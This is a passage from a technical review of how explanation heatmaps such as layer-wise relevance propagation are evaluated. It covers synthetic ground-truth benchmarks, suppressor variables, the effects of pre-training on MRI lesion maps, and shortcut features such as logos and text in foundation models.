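The results on CLEVR-XAI also seem to contradict the randomisation test. Gradients and Grad-CAM pass that test but score poorly on CLEVR-XAI, while guided backpropagation fails it and scores fairly well. The clearest case is the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which scores highest although its maps barely depend on the upper layers. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation test is too far removed from the prediction task. They also suggest that rank-one convergence may matter only in very deep networks, whereas theirs has 12 layers.

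The role of the question in CLEVR-XAI explains more than network depth does. Convergence makes a map insensitive to the label, which here is the answer, but the question is an input. Changing the question changes which neurons are active, and therefore how the rule divides relevance in every layer the question reaches. The map can then move from one object to another, even if it would look the same for every answer. Depth is not a convincing explanation, since Sixt and colleagues found almost complete convergence in a network with only six layers.

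CLEVR-XAI does not test whether the heatmap depends on the answer, because it includes heatmaps only for the answer the network gave. If the question is about a ball's material, the heatmaps for "metal" and "rubber" should both highlight the ball, so a method that produces the same heatmap for both answers can get a perfect score.

The network's structure also helps keep relevance near the target, because each of the 49 cells depends on a window of only 31 × 31 pixels. Once relevance reaches the right cell, the convolutional layers cannot spread it outside that window.

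An ordinary image classifier receives no question that could steer the map in this way. The high score on CLEVR-XAI is good evidence that the rule can find the object a network has selected, but it provides little evidence about whether a copyright tag supports "horse" more than "sofa". Testing that would require comparing maps for different labels and checking their signs.

### Measuring the truth on the network itself

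A remaining weakness of CLEVR-XAI and the geoscience tests is that the correct map comes from the data, while LRP explains the network. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead measure the importance of each part of an input on the network under test:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

FunnyBirds is a set of computer-generated images of birds made of parts such as beaks and wings. Because the images are synthetic, researchers can remove a wing cleanly instead of covering it with a grey patch. The change in the network's output shows whether the wing raised or lowered that output, and by how much. This measurement remains valid even if the network relies on the wrong part. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. The nine explanation methods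 they test treat the network as a black box, so LRP is not among them, but the same measurements could be used to test it.

This approach gives one value for a whole wing, so it cannot show whether the relevance is in the right place within the wing. It also misses redundant evidence, such as two wings that would each be enough to identify the bird.

Other new benchmarks still take the correct map from the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some of them very small, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, where they are less conspicuous than objects on a grey surface. The paper argues that the background does not predict the label, so highlighting it is "definitely an error". But a network that detects a shape's outline has to compare the pixels on both sides of it, including background pixels.

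## Shapes in correlated noise

In an image, a suppressor can be a background pixel that contains no information about the label but has the same noise as the object. The network can use the pixel to subtract the noise, and a map that follows this calculation will assign relevance to it. Stefan Haufe and his colleagues regard this relevance as an error and have built test images to measure how much of it LRP and similar methods produce.

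### A pixel that contains only noise

Suppose a label y is either 1 or −1. Pixel 1 records the label plus some noise n, and pixel 2 records the same noise alone:

x₁ = y + n, x₂ = n

The best classifier is a single neuron that subtracts the second pixel from the first, f = x₁ − x₂ = y, and it is always right. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, a classifier that uses only pixel 1 is right 63% of the time. A classifier that uses only pixel 2 can do no better than chance.

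For two pictures with the label 1, LRP gives these values:

| Noise | Pixels | Score | LRP-0 | Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Alpha-1-beta-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (4, 3) | 1 | (4, −3) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| −3 | (−2, −3) | 1 | (−2, 3) | (−1, 2) | (0, 1) |

The two pictures have the same label and score but very different maps. With LRP-0, pixel 2 counts heavily against the label in the first picture and heavily for it in the second. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule gives pixel 2 no relevance in the first picture and all of it in the second. For this label, pixel 2 gets all the relevance whenever the noise is below −1.

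The LRP-0 maps would pass a deletion test. Setting pixel 2 to zero raises the score from 1 to 4 in the first picture and lowers it from 1 to −2 in the second, which reverses the answer. These changes match the relevance values of −3 and 3 exactly.

Averaging the two LRP-0 maps gives (1, 0), which correctly singles out the informative pixel, but averaging their absolute values gives (3, 3). The benchmarks below use absolute values, so they measure how strongly a method marks a suppressor in individual pictures, whether or not the signs would cancel over many pictures.

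### Suppressors with larger weights than the signal

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general case, in which the noise in the two pixels is correlated but not identical. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the weights of the best linear classifier have the ratio

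w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in pixel 1 as in pixel 2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the informative pixel's. The paper warns that someone reading the weights could conclude that the suppressor is more than twice as important.

This ratio exaggerates the problem for LRP-0, because the rule multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, and pixel 2 has small values in this example. For a positive correlation, the root-mean-square relevance of pixel 2 divided by that of pixel 1 is c · s₁ / √(1 + s₁²), which is always below 1 but comes close when the noise is strong and almost identical in both pixels. In a single picture, the suppressor can still get more relevance than the informative pixel, as in the example with (−2, 3).

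The paper derives formulas for about a dozen methods, and most of them give the suppressor some importance. Pixel flipping does too, if one treats it as a measure of importance. Removing pixel 2 increases the classifier's average squared error by

α² · c² · s₁², with α = 1 / √(1 + (c · s₁ / s₂)²)

This is positive for any correlation other than zero, which is why a map that marks suppressors passes deletion tests.

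Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the Shapley value, and both also credit the suppressor, including the one they call true to the data. That version gives pixel 2 no credit when it comes first in the ordering, but some when it comes after pixel 1, because it then helps separate the label from the noise. A method can therefore be true to the data in this sense and still mark pixels that are not associated with the label.

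The methods that correctly give pixel 2 zero importance all use the training data. The simplest, called the linear activation pattern, is the covariance of each pixel with the classifier's output. For the original two pixels, with both labels equally common, it is

Cov(x₁, f) = Cov(y + n, y) = 1

Cov(x₂, f) = Cov(n, y) = 0

### A distractor in the corner

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, apply the same idea to images of 8 × 8 pixels. The label determines the brightness of two blobs, one in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. A random "distractor" adds a second pattern to the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covers the whole image. The right half therefore contains no information about the label, but a classifier can use the upper right corner to remove the distractor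 from the upper left.

The team generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfect at the highest strength. They tested LRP-0 and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, along with other methods. In the example they show, both LRP rules assigned about as much relevance to the upper right corner as to the upper left, and much less to the lower left, which contains the signal without the distractor.

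Across all datasets, LRP was moderately good at ranking informative pixels above the rest. The activation pattern came close to a perfect ranking at the highest signal strength, while permutation importance, which shuffles one pixel's values between images, was slightly better than chance. In a harder version, the team removed the lower left blob so the classifier had to rely more on the suppressor. The precision of the methods that mark suppressors then fell significantly.

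Because the classifier is linear, its weights show directly that it uses the upper right corner, and LRP-0 computes each pixel's contribution exactly. The map scores low entirely because the benchmark defines a correct map as one that includes only pixels associated with the label.

### T and L shapes on three backgrounds

Deep networks solve harder problems, so Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each contains one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, in the form of a T or an L. There are four classification problems:

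- In the linear problem, a T near the top left means one label and an L near the bottom right means the other.
- The multiplicative problem uses the same positions, but the shape changes the strength of the background noise instead of being added to it.
- In the rigid problem, a single T or L appears at a random position, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes are always present, each either lighter or darker than the background. The label depends on whether they match.

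Each problem has three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel varies independently; correlated noise, which is heavily blurred white noise; and grey photographs from ImageNet. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels just outside a shape are suppressors that reveal much of the noise inside it.

Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each of the 12 combinations. They used a linear classifier for the linear problem only, and a fully connected and a convolutional network for all four. They adjusted the strength of the shapes until average accuracy reached at least 80%. For the fully connected network, this gave:

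| Problem | White noise: signal weight, accuracy | Correlated noise: signal weight, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03, 87.9% | 0.02, 100.0% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64, 85.8% | 0.04, 89.2% |
| Rigid | 0.575, 88.9% | 0.375, 99.5% |
| XOR | 0.1, 99.9% | 0.1, 100.0% |

In the first three problems, the networks were more accurate in correlated noise even though the shapes were fainter. They probably did better by using the surrounding pixels to cancel the noise, as the two-pixel classifier does. This is indirect evidence that the networks rely on suppressors.

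The team tested sixteen explanation methods and four comparison maps made without using the network: two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random numbers, and the image itself. Their measures included mass accuracy and the earth mover's distance, which is based on how far relevance would have to move to cover the shape exactly.

Most methods scored lower with correlated noise than with white noise, and the drop in mass accuracy was clearest in the rigid problem. The paper plots LRP's scores for each background but doesn't give the values, and it describes the methods as performing similarly within most combinations of problem and network. On photographs, the fully connected network's maps tended to highlight the background, while the convolutional network's maps did well in the rigid problem.

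In correlated noise, the Laplace filter, which ignores the network, beat nearly every explanation method on the rigid and XOR problems. Clark and colleagues also report that popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps. But when scored by precision, the share of the top-ranked pixels that lie on the shape, most methods beat the maps that ignore the network in most cases.

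An edge filter has an unfair advantage on a blurred background because the shape's outline is the only sharp structure in the picture. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the rigid problem for a similar reason, since its shapes had to be very conspicuous before the networks could learn the task. The filter succeeds without using the label, which shows that a method can score well on this test without explaining the network.

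The choice of LRP rule also limits the conclusions. The team used Captum's default settings, which apply the epsilon rule in every layer. This setup also did very badly on CLEVR-XAI, where the alpha-1-beta-0 rule did well. The results are therefore weak evidence about composite rules, which practitioners are more likely to use.

### Suppressors or conspicuous edges

The success of edge filters suggests another explanation for relevance on uninformative pixels, which is that the methods mark whatever stands out. *Feature salience* compared the two explanations using photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. The researchers trained convolutional networks on three versions of the dataset:

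- A translucent watermark covers part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which makes it a shortcut.
- The watermark appears on half the pictures of each animal. It says nothing about the label, but may act as a suppressor because the network can benefit from removing it from the animal underneath.
- No picture has a watermark.

The networks trained on the first version did rely on the watermark. The probability that they gave a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture fell from 92% to 79% when they were tested on the second version.

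The researchers then used five methods to explain copies of the same test pictures with and without the watermark. For LRP, they used the epsilon and alpha-beta rules with the settings from the horse study. The watermark was bright in the maps for all three groups of networks, including those trained without watermarks. If the maps reflected what each network had learned, it should have been much brighter for the first group than for the others. The watermark's presence in the test picture accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the relevance of that area, while its role in training accounted for at most 3%.

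Suppression therefore seems to contribute little to the brightness of such marks, and a bright watermark in a heatmap is poor evidence of a shortcut. This makes the edited horse and car pictures more important as evidence in the case of the copyright tag.

Some of the relevance on an unfamiliar watermark may be faithful. The networks trained without watermarks ranked 90% of pairs correctly on clean pictures and 87% when half the pictures had the mark, so the mark did affect their output. The researchers also took absolute values, which hides whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or "cat". Signed maps might have separated the three groups better.

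### Whether relevance on a suppressor is an error

Haufe and colleagues count any relevance on pixel 2 as a false positive because the pixel has no statistical association with the label. They also question whether the classifier "uses" the pixel in any meaningful sense. When the noise in a real picture rises from 3 to 4, both pixels rise and the score stays at 1. Across the dataset, the output depends only on the label and is unrelated to pixel 2.

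Defenders of faithfulness consider a different change, in which someone edits only pixel 2, from 3 to 4. The score then falls from 1 to 0, and they expect a map of the classifier to show this effect. Chen and colleagues take this view for most applications, because the purpose of those applications is to explain the model itself.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises a similar disagreement about Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend changing inputs independently for almost all purposes, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that this tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur.

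Pixel 2 can also be evidence when combined with pixel 1. Someone who knows only that pixel 1 is −2 would guess that the label is −1. If they then learn that pixel 2 is −3, they know the noise and can tell that the label is 1. The paper on the linear benchmark acknowledges this conditional link but argues that features with no other link to the label may be of little practical interest.

| Question about pixel 2 | Answer |
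|---|---|
| Does it predict the label by itself? | No |
| Does it help to predict the label together with pixel 1? | Yes |
| Does the output vary with it across real pictures? | No |
| Does the output change if someone edits only this pixel? | Yes |

The strict definition does not handle the XOR problem in XAI-TRIS well. For both labels, any given pixel of the T is lighter than the background in half the pictures and darker in the other half. The pixel alone is therefore as unrelated to the label as a suppressor is, yet a correct map has to include it. Clark and colleagues sensibly also accept pixels that determine the label by construction, but a statistical test of single pixels still cannot always distinguish the signal from a suppressor.

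The paper on the linear benchmark describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. If the normal level is 10 in women and 14 in men, and the disease raises it by 3, then a woman with a level of 13 is ill, while a man with a level of 14 is healthy. A good model therefore subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so a faithful map gives relevance to sex.

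A doctor who sees this map may wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease, or may know that this is false and wrongly reject the model. But a map that leaves sex dark can also mislead, because a doctor may infer that the recorded sex has no effect on the diagnosis. If a clerk records the woman as a man, the model compares her level of 13 with the normal level of 14 for men and misses the disease.

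An auditor of a hiring model faces the same two risks. Relevance on the applicant's sex may look like discrimination even if the model uses sex only to correct a test score. If the map shows none, the auditor may conclude that the model ignores sex, even though it treats a man and a woman with the same test score differently.

Suppressors can also stop working. If a new scanner produced independent noise in the two pixels, subtracting pixel 2 would add noise instead of removing it. With a standard deviation of 3 in each pixel, the classifier's accuracy would fall from 100% to 59%, below the 63% possible with pixel 1 alone. An engineer could anticipate this drop only by knowing that the classifier depends on pixel 2.

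Each side is therefore right about its own question. Haufe and colleagues accept that several kinds of explanation can be correct, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of the inputs the model uses. For a linear classifier, LRP-0 correctly describes the calculation. The mistake is to read its positive values as evidence for the label, which is how Bach and colleagues described them.

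### Correcting the map with training data

Two methods from 2018, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, apply the covariance idea to neural networks. They use the training data to estimate how each neuron's inputs vary with its output, then use these estimates, called patterns, in the backward pass. For the two-pixel classifier, PatternAttribution multiplies the weights (1, −1) by the pattern (1, 0) and correctly returns (1, 0).

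Both did very well on the linear benchmark, but their maps for single images closely resembled the dataset's average map and showed little of the particular image. On XAI-TRIS, they were the best methods for the XOR problem, where the shapes never move, and did worse when the shapes changed position.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, proposed PatternLocal, which makes the correction separately for each picture:

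1. Approximate the network near the picture with a linear model. LIME, a common method for this, fits the linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the picture.
2. Take the training pictures and give more weight to those that resemble the picture in question.
3. Compute the linear model's output ỹ for each training picture.
4. Measure how each feature varies with that output:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

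The constant λ stabilises the result when there are few similar pictures. A feature can be a single pixel or a segment of the picture.

The paper proves that a suppressor gets exactly zero in a small XOR example with three inputs. The proof assumes that inputs have the same covariances near the picture as in the whole dataset. This assumption fails in a very small neighbourhood, where the inputs would vary almost independently and the formula would return the linear model's weights, including the suppressor's. The neighbourhood therefore has to be small enough for a linear model to fit, but large enough to preserve the correlations that identify the suppressor.

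Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with LIME, five gradient-based methods and two edge filters on the T and L shapes, but did not test LRP. PatternLocal was clearly the best in the XOR problem and in the rigid problem with white noise. In the rigid problem with correlated noise, it beat the other explanation methods but was no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse. When the researchers gradually replaced white noise with correlated noise in the XOR problem, every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same. This is good evidence that PatternLocal removes the effect of suppressors.

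They also used brain scans with artificial lesions. The next table gives the earth mover's distance from the correct map and the share of relevance outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. The last two columns include only features with importance above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, all features | Share outside, all features | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, above 0.9 |
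|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
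| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

Measured over all features, PatternLocal did worse than every method except LIME. When only features above the threshold were counted, which Gjølbye and colleagues consider more realistic, it had the smallest distance. But 83% of its relevance still fell outside the lesions, more than for any of the gradient-based methods, although their results varied widely between scans. This is partly because PatternLocal worked with whole segments of the scan, whose borders do not match those of the lesions. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" does not fit these figures.

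The comparison also depended on tuning. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, while the edge filters, the gradient, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT had none. The researchers chose settings by comparing each method's maps with the correct masks on separate validation images, but a hospital has no such masks.

PatternLocal needs representative training data, which the buyer of a finished classifier may not have. It also assumes that the same position means roughly the same thing in every picture, which is reasonable for medical scans taken from a standard angle but not for holiday photographs.

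LRP users with such aligned images can try a simpler check, based on a suggestion in the paper on the linear benchmark. They can test which pixels are statistically associated with the label and compare the result with the heatmap. A pixel that is bright in the heatmap but has no association with the label may be a suppressor. It may also be informative only in combination with other pixels, like the pixels of the two shapes in the XOR problem, so the check can identify only possible suppressors.

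## Pre-trained networks: artificial brain lesions and inherited shortcuts

Few hospitals have enough labelled scans to train a deep network from scratch, so developers usually take a pre-trained network and fine-tune it by continuing its training on the new task. Features from the earlier training can add unnecessary highlights to a heatmap or become shortcuts, and researchers have looked for both effects.

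### Round and irregular lesions on real brains

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, used artificial lesions to measure how pre-training affects heatmaps. They placed three to five white spots on each slice from the brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The spots resemble white matter hyperintensities, which are common in ageing brains. The spots are all round in half of the images and all irregular in the other half, and the network has to tell the two kinds of image apart. This task avoids a problem with the more natural choice between "lesions" and "healthy", which is that it is hard to say which pixels a correct map of a healthy brain should highlight.

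To sort the spots by shape, the team compared each spot's area A with the area of a circle that has the same perimeter p:

compactness = 4πA / p²

A circle has a compactness of 1, a square 0.79, and a strip ten times as long as it is wide 0.26. Round spots had to be above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

The experiment used two pre-trained versions of the VGG-16 network. One had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other to tell male from female brains using 24,924 slices without lesions. The team fine-tuned both on the lesion task at five depths, using slices from people who weren't in the male-female training data. As the paper describes it, the shallowest fine-tuning updated the convolutional layers before the first pooling step (where the network shrinks its grid of values) and froze the later ones. Each deeper level updated one more block of layers, and the last updated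 the whole network. The team trained 15 networks with different random seeds at each depth and kept the most accurate.

The team scored each map by its precision. If the lesions in an image cover n pixels, precision is the share of the map's n brightest pixels that lie in a lesion. This is the same measure as rank accuracy in CLEVR-XAI. All comparisons used the same 2,371 test images, which every network had classified correctly. The baselines were two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace) and the maps of an untrained VGG-16, which was right half the time. For LRP, the team used Captum's default settings and took absolute values, as in the test with T and L shapes.

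### How pre-training changed the maps

All the networks classified more than 90% of the images correctly, except with the shallowest fine-tuning. The ImageNet networks were more accurate than the MRI networks. But when the team fine-tuned only one or two blocks, the ImageNet networks' maps were less precise than the MRI networks' maps with every explanation method, including LRP. Deeper fine-tuning generally improved precision, although for some methods it levelled off or fell slightly at four blocks.

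The paper shows LRP's precision in box plots but gives no numerical values for it. It singles out deconvolution and, to some extent, guided backpropagation for large gaps between the two histories. For all methods, precision ranged from very good to very poor across images, even though the networks classified every image in the comparison correctly.

More accurate networks tended to produce more precise maps, so the higher accuracy of the ImageNet networks could have hidden part of the effect of pre-training. Oliveira and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with five networks of similar accuracy for each pre-training history and depth. In this comparison, MRI pre-training gave more precise maps for every method.

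Matching accuracy is a sensible control, but because the ImageNet networks were usually more accurate, a matched set has to include unusually weak ImageNet networks or unusually strong MRI ones. The pre-training datasets also differ in size and number of labels, as well as subject matter. ImageNet has over a million photographs and 1,000 labels, while the MRI task had about 25,000 slices and two labels. The only network without pre-training had not learned the lesion task, so the experiment cannot show whether MRI pre-training improves the maps or ImageNet pre-training worsens them.

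Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the results challenge the popular view that a network's first layers transfer well between kinds of images. Their description of the fine-tuning does not fit this conclusion well. If the shallowest version updated only the first block, the poor maps came from networks whose first layers had adapted to brain scans but whose later layers had not.

Low precision also doesn't necessarily mean that much relevance fell outside the lesions. All the lesions in an image have the same shape, so the network could classify the image from just one of them. A faithful map would then leave the others dark, and the rest of the n "brightest" pixels would be faint ones from elsewhere. In many cases, the maps did miss some of the lesions. A network that classifies lesions by shape may also need only their outlines, so a faithful map could leave their interiors dark too.

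### Explanations for the stray relevance

If some of the relevance falls on healthy tissue, the network may be using brain structure, for instance as a suppressor that helps it separate a lesion from the tissue behind it. Or the relevance may flow through features left over from pre-training that the decision doesn't need. Oliveira and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and suggest that leftover representations of things like cats and dogs harm methods that send a network's activity backwards.

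How this could happen depends on the propagation rule. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule assigns relevance to whatever strongly activated the network, so features from pre-training easily receive it. The epsilon rule, which the lesion study used, is close to gradient × input. It assigns no relevance to a pixel whose value has no effect at all, but it can still highlight tissue that makes no practical difference.

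A hypothetical neuron has three inputs: a lesion pixel L and two neighbouring pixels of healthy tissue, b₁ and b₂, which have the same value in every scan.

f = L + 2b₁ − 2b₂

The last two terms are a contrast detector left over from photographs. They cancel in every scan, so the score is always L. Fine-tuning does not remove them, because equal pixels produce equal corrections to both weights, and the difference between the weights stays as it was. When all three pixels are 1, the maps are:

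| | L | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| LRP-0, absolute values | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

In all three maps, the brightest pixel is healthy tissue, so the precision is zero. A deletion test would support the LRP-0 map, because setting b₁ alone to zero lowers the score by 2. But replacing the tissue with another person's changes both pixels together and leaves the score the same. The dispute over suppressors depends on the same choice between changing one pixel alone and changing both together, and changing both is more realistic for a real scan.

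*Feature salience* supports a third explanation, that LRP highlights conspicuous structures whatever the network has learned. The bright watermark in that study received about twice the average relevance per pixel. The researchers then repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same and the networks learned equally well. The watermark now lowered the relevance of its area under the epsilon rule, but still raised it under the alpha-beta rule. The epsilon rule evidently followed the raw pixel values, while the alpha-beta rule was more sensitive to edges.

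Brightness can explain why healthy tissue appears in the lesion maps, but not why it appears more often after ImageNet pre-training, since both groups of networks received the same images. In the watermark experiment, networks trained without watermarks gave them more relevance than the other networks did. Compared with networks trained on uninformative watermarks, this difference accounted for 10% of the variation with the epsilon rule and 17% with the alpha-beta rule. By analogy, a network pre-trained on brain images may have learned to ignore ordinary tissue, while one pre-trained on photographs has not.

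### The missing intervention

The lesion study compares each map with the position of the lesions. It does not measure how the network's score changes when the brain behind the lesions changes, so it cannot show whether the network uses brain structure or the map highlights structure that the network does not use. Higher accuracy would not show this either, because a network can classify the lesions correctly in both cases.

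The images are unusually well suited to such a test, because the researchers made them from two separate parts. They could keep the lesions and place them on another person's brain:

1. Choose an image and record the network's score.
2. Replace the brain slice but keep the lesions, together with a narrow margin of tissue around them so that their contrast stays the same.
3. Record how much the score changes, and repeat with many slices.
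4. Replace only the areas that were bright in the heatmap, then dark areas of the same size.
5. Compare ImageNet and MRI networks of equal accuracy.

If the network uses brain structure, the score should vary with the slice, and replacing bright areas should change it more than replacing dark ones. If the score hardly changes, the bright tissue is, for practical purposes, an artefact.

Researchers could also test whether features from pre-training are responsible by switching off the channels that carry relevance to healthy tissue, much as Dreyer and colleagues switched off the dog channels of an object detector. If the network doesn't need those channels, switching them off would remove the stray relevance and leave the score almost unchanged. Researchers could then train networks on the lesions from random weights to measure how much relevance strays without pre-training.

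### Changing only the last layer

Pre-training may not be the main cause of such differences. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze pre-trained networks and trained only a new classification layer on top. They found that how this layer is trained can change LRP maps drastically, even when the predictions stay identical.

The reason lies in the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It responds only to differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Suppose the last layer receives a lesion feature and a brain-outline feature, both with a value of 1:

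| | Weights for "round" | Weights for "irregular" | Scores | Probability of "round" | LRP-0 relevance for "round" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 88% | (1, 0) |
| Second layer | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 4 and 2 | 88% | (1, 3) |

The two layers always give the same probabilities, but the second one sends three quarters of the relevance to the outline of the brain. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both layers. Oliveira and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, so this effect could have contributed to the stray relevance they found. One remedy is to explain the difference between the two scores, which is 2 in both rows and comes entirely from the lesion feature.

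Gairola and colleagues showed the effect with two such equivalent layers on one frozen network. On a grid test like that of Rao and colleagues, where an evenly spread map scores 25%, LRP scored 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

They then compared ordinary cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy, which treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and therefore penalises a shared shift. These are the LRP scores for a ResNet-50 with four kinds of pre-training:

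| Pre-training | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and the other three learned from pictures without labels. Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the last layer is trained matters much more than the type of pre-training. For LRP, their figures show that the last layer's training matters, but not that it matters much more than pre-training. Switching the last layer's training objective changed the score by 18 to 40 points, but CLIP and DINO differed by 41 points with binary cross-entropy. Their experiment used only everyday photographs, so it doesn't contradict the finding that photographs are a poor preparation for brain scans.

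### Text, logos and people in foundation models

A foundation model is a network that developers pre-train on a very large dataset, usually without task-specific labels, and then reuse for many purposes. Every classifier built on such a model could inherit its shortcuts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in four models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which appeared in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The models were CLIP; PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and their captions; and SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images alone.

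A model without labels has no score for "horse" to explain. It turns an image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), and similar images should get similar lists. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore explained the similarity of two images, the sum of the products Φₖ(x) · Φₖ(x′). Their method, BiLRP, computes an ordinary LRP map of each number for each image and multiplies the two maps:

R(p, q) = Σₖ Rₚ(Φₖ(x)) · R_q(Φₖ(x′))

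The result is a relevance score for each pair of locations, p in the first image and q in the second. Suppose the network represents each X-ray by a single number. The first X-ray's number is 3, with 2 from a printed label and 1 from the lungs. The second's is 4, with 3 from a label and 1 from the lungs. Their similarity is the product, 12. Pairing label with label contributes 6, lungs with lungs 1, and label with lungs 5.

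#### Chest X-rays

The team combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed COVID-19. They trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations of the images, and its class-balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images) was 88.6%. The NIH images raised this figure because the classifier got all of them right. On the GitHub images alone, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier labeled 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as having it.

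BiLRP attributed the similarity between COVID-19 scans to text printed on the images, and LRP maps of the final classifier also highlighted such annotations. This is consistent with the classifier's errors, because the annotations differ between the two collections. But the team did not retest the classifier with the text erased. The collections may also differ in other ways, and LRP tends to highlight conspicuous marks such as printed letters. The false-positive rate is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 25 test images.

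#### Logos on trucks

The evidence from trucks is better because the team changed the pictures. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight ImageNet truck labels. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. The team then inserted a similar logo into every test picture, so it no longer indicated any label. In the fish comparison, they used 16 labels and selected the pictures that contained people.

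| Network | Trucks | Trucks, all with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy when every truck had a logo. Over half of its errors (55.1%) were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other networks. The logo shifted predictions towards the label it had accompanied in training, as the copyright tag did when Lapuschkin and colleagues added it to a picture of a sports car.

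Kauffmann and colleagues also traced the shortcut to the pre-trained part of the classifier. They removed the channels of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text. With five channels removed, accuracy was 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% on those with logos, so the weakness had almost disappeared. Removing 20 channels lowered both figures to 81.2%, presumably because some of those channels were also useful for classification.

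The shortcut required both CLIP's sensitivity to text and truck pictures with logos that predicted a label. The linear classifier learned the link between logo and label from these pictures. The supervised network, trained on ImageNet pictures and labels, hardly used the logo. CLIP is better described as passing on a strong response to text, which becomes a shortcut when text happens to predict the label in the new data. This response makes sense for a model that matches pictures with captions, since words in a picture often help to identify its caption.

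#### People holding fish

The fish results are harder to interpret. BiLRP and LRP highlighted the faces of the people holding the fish for CLIP, and their bodies for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The team rebalanced the pictures with people so that a person's presence favoured certain labels less strongly. Barlow Twins then lost 7.5 points and SimCLR 3.6, compared with 2.0 for the supervised network. More than 70% of these two models' errors went to the six labels whose pictures most often include people, against 55.4% for the supervised network. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the training method is responsible. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise two crops of one picture as related, and a person in the middle of the picture is often enough for that.

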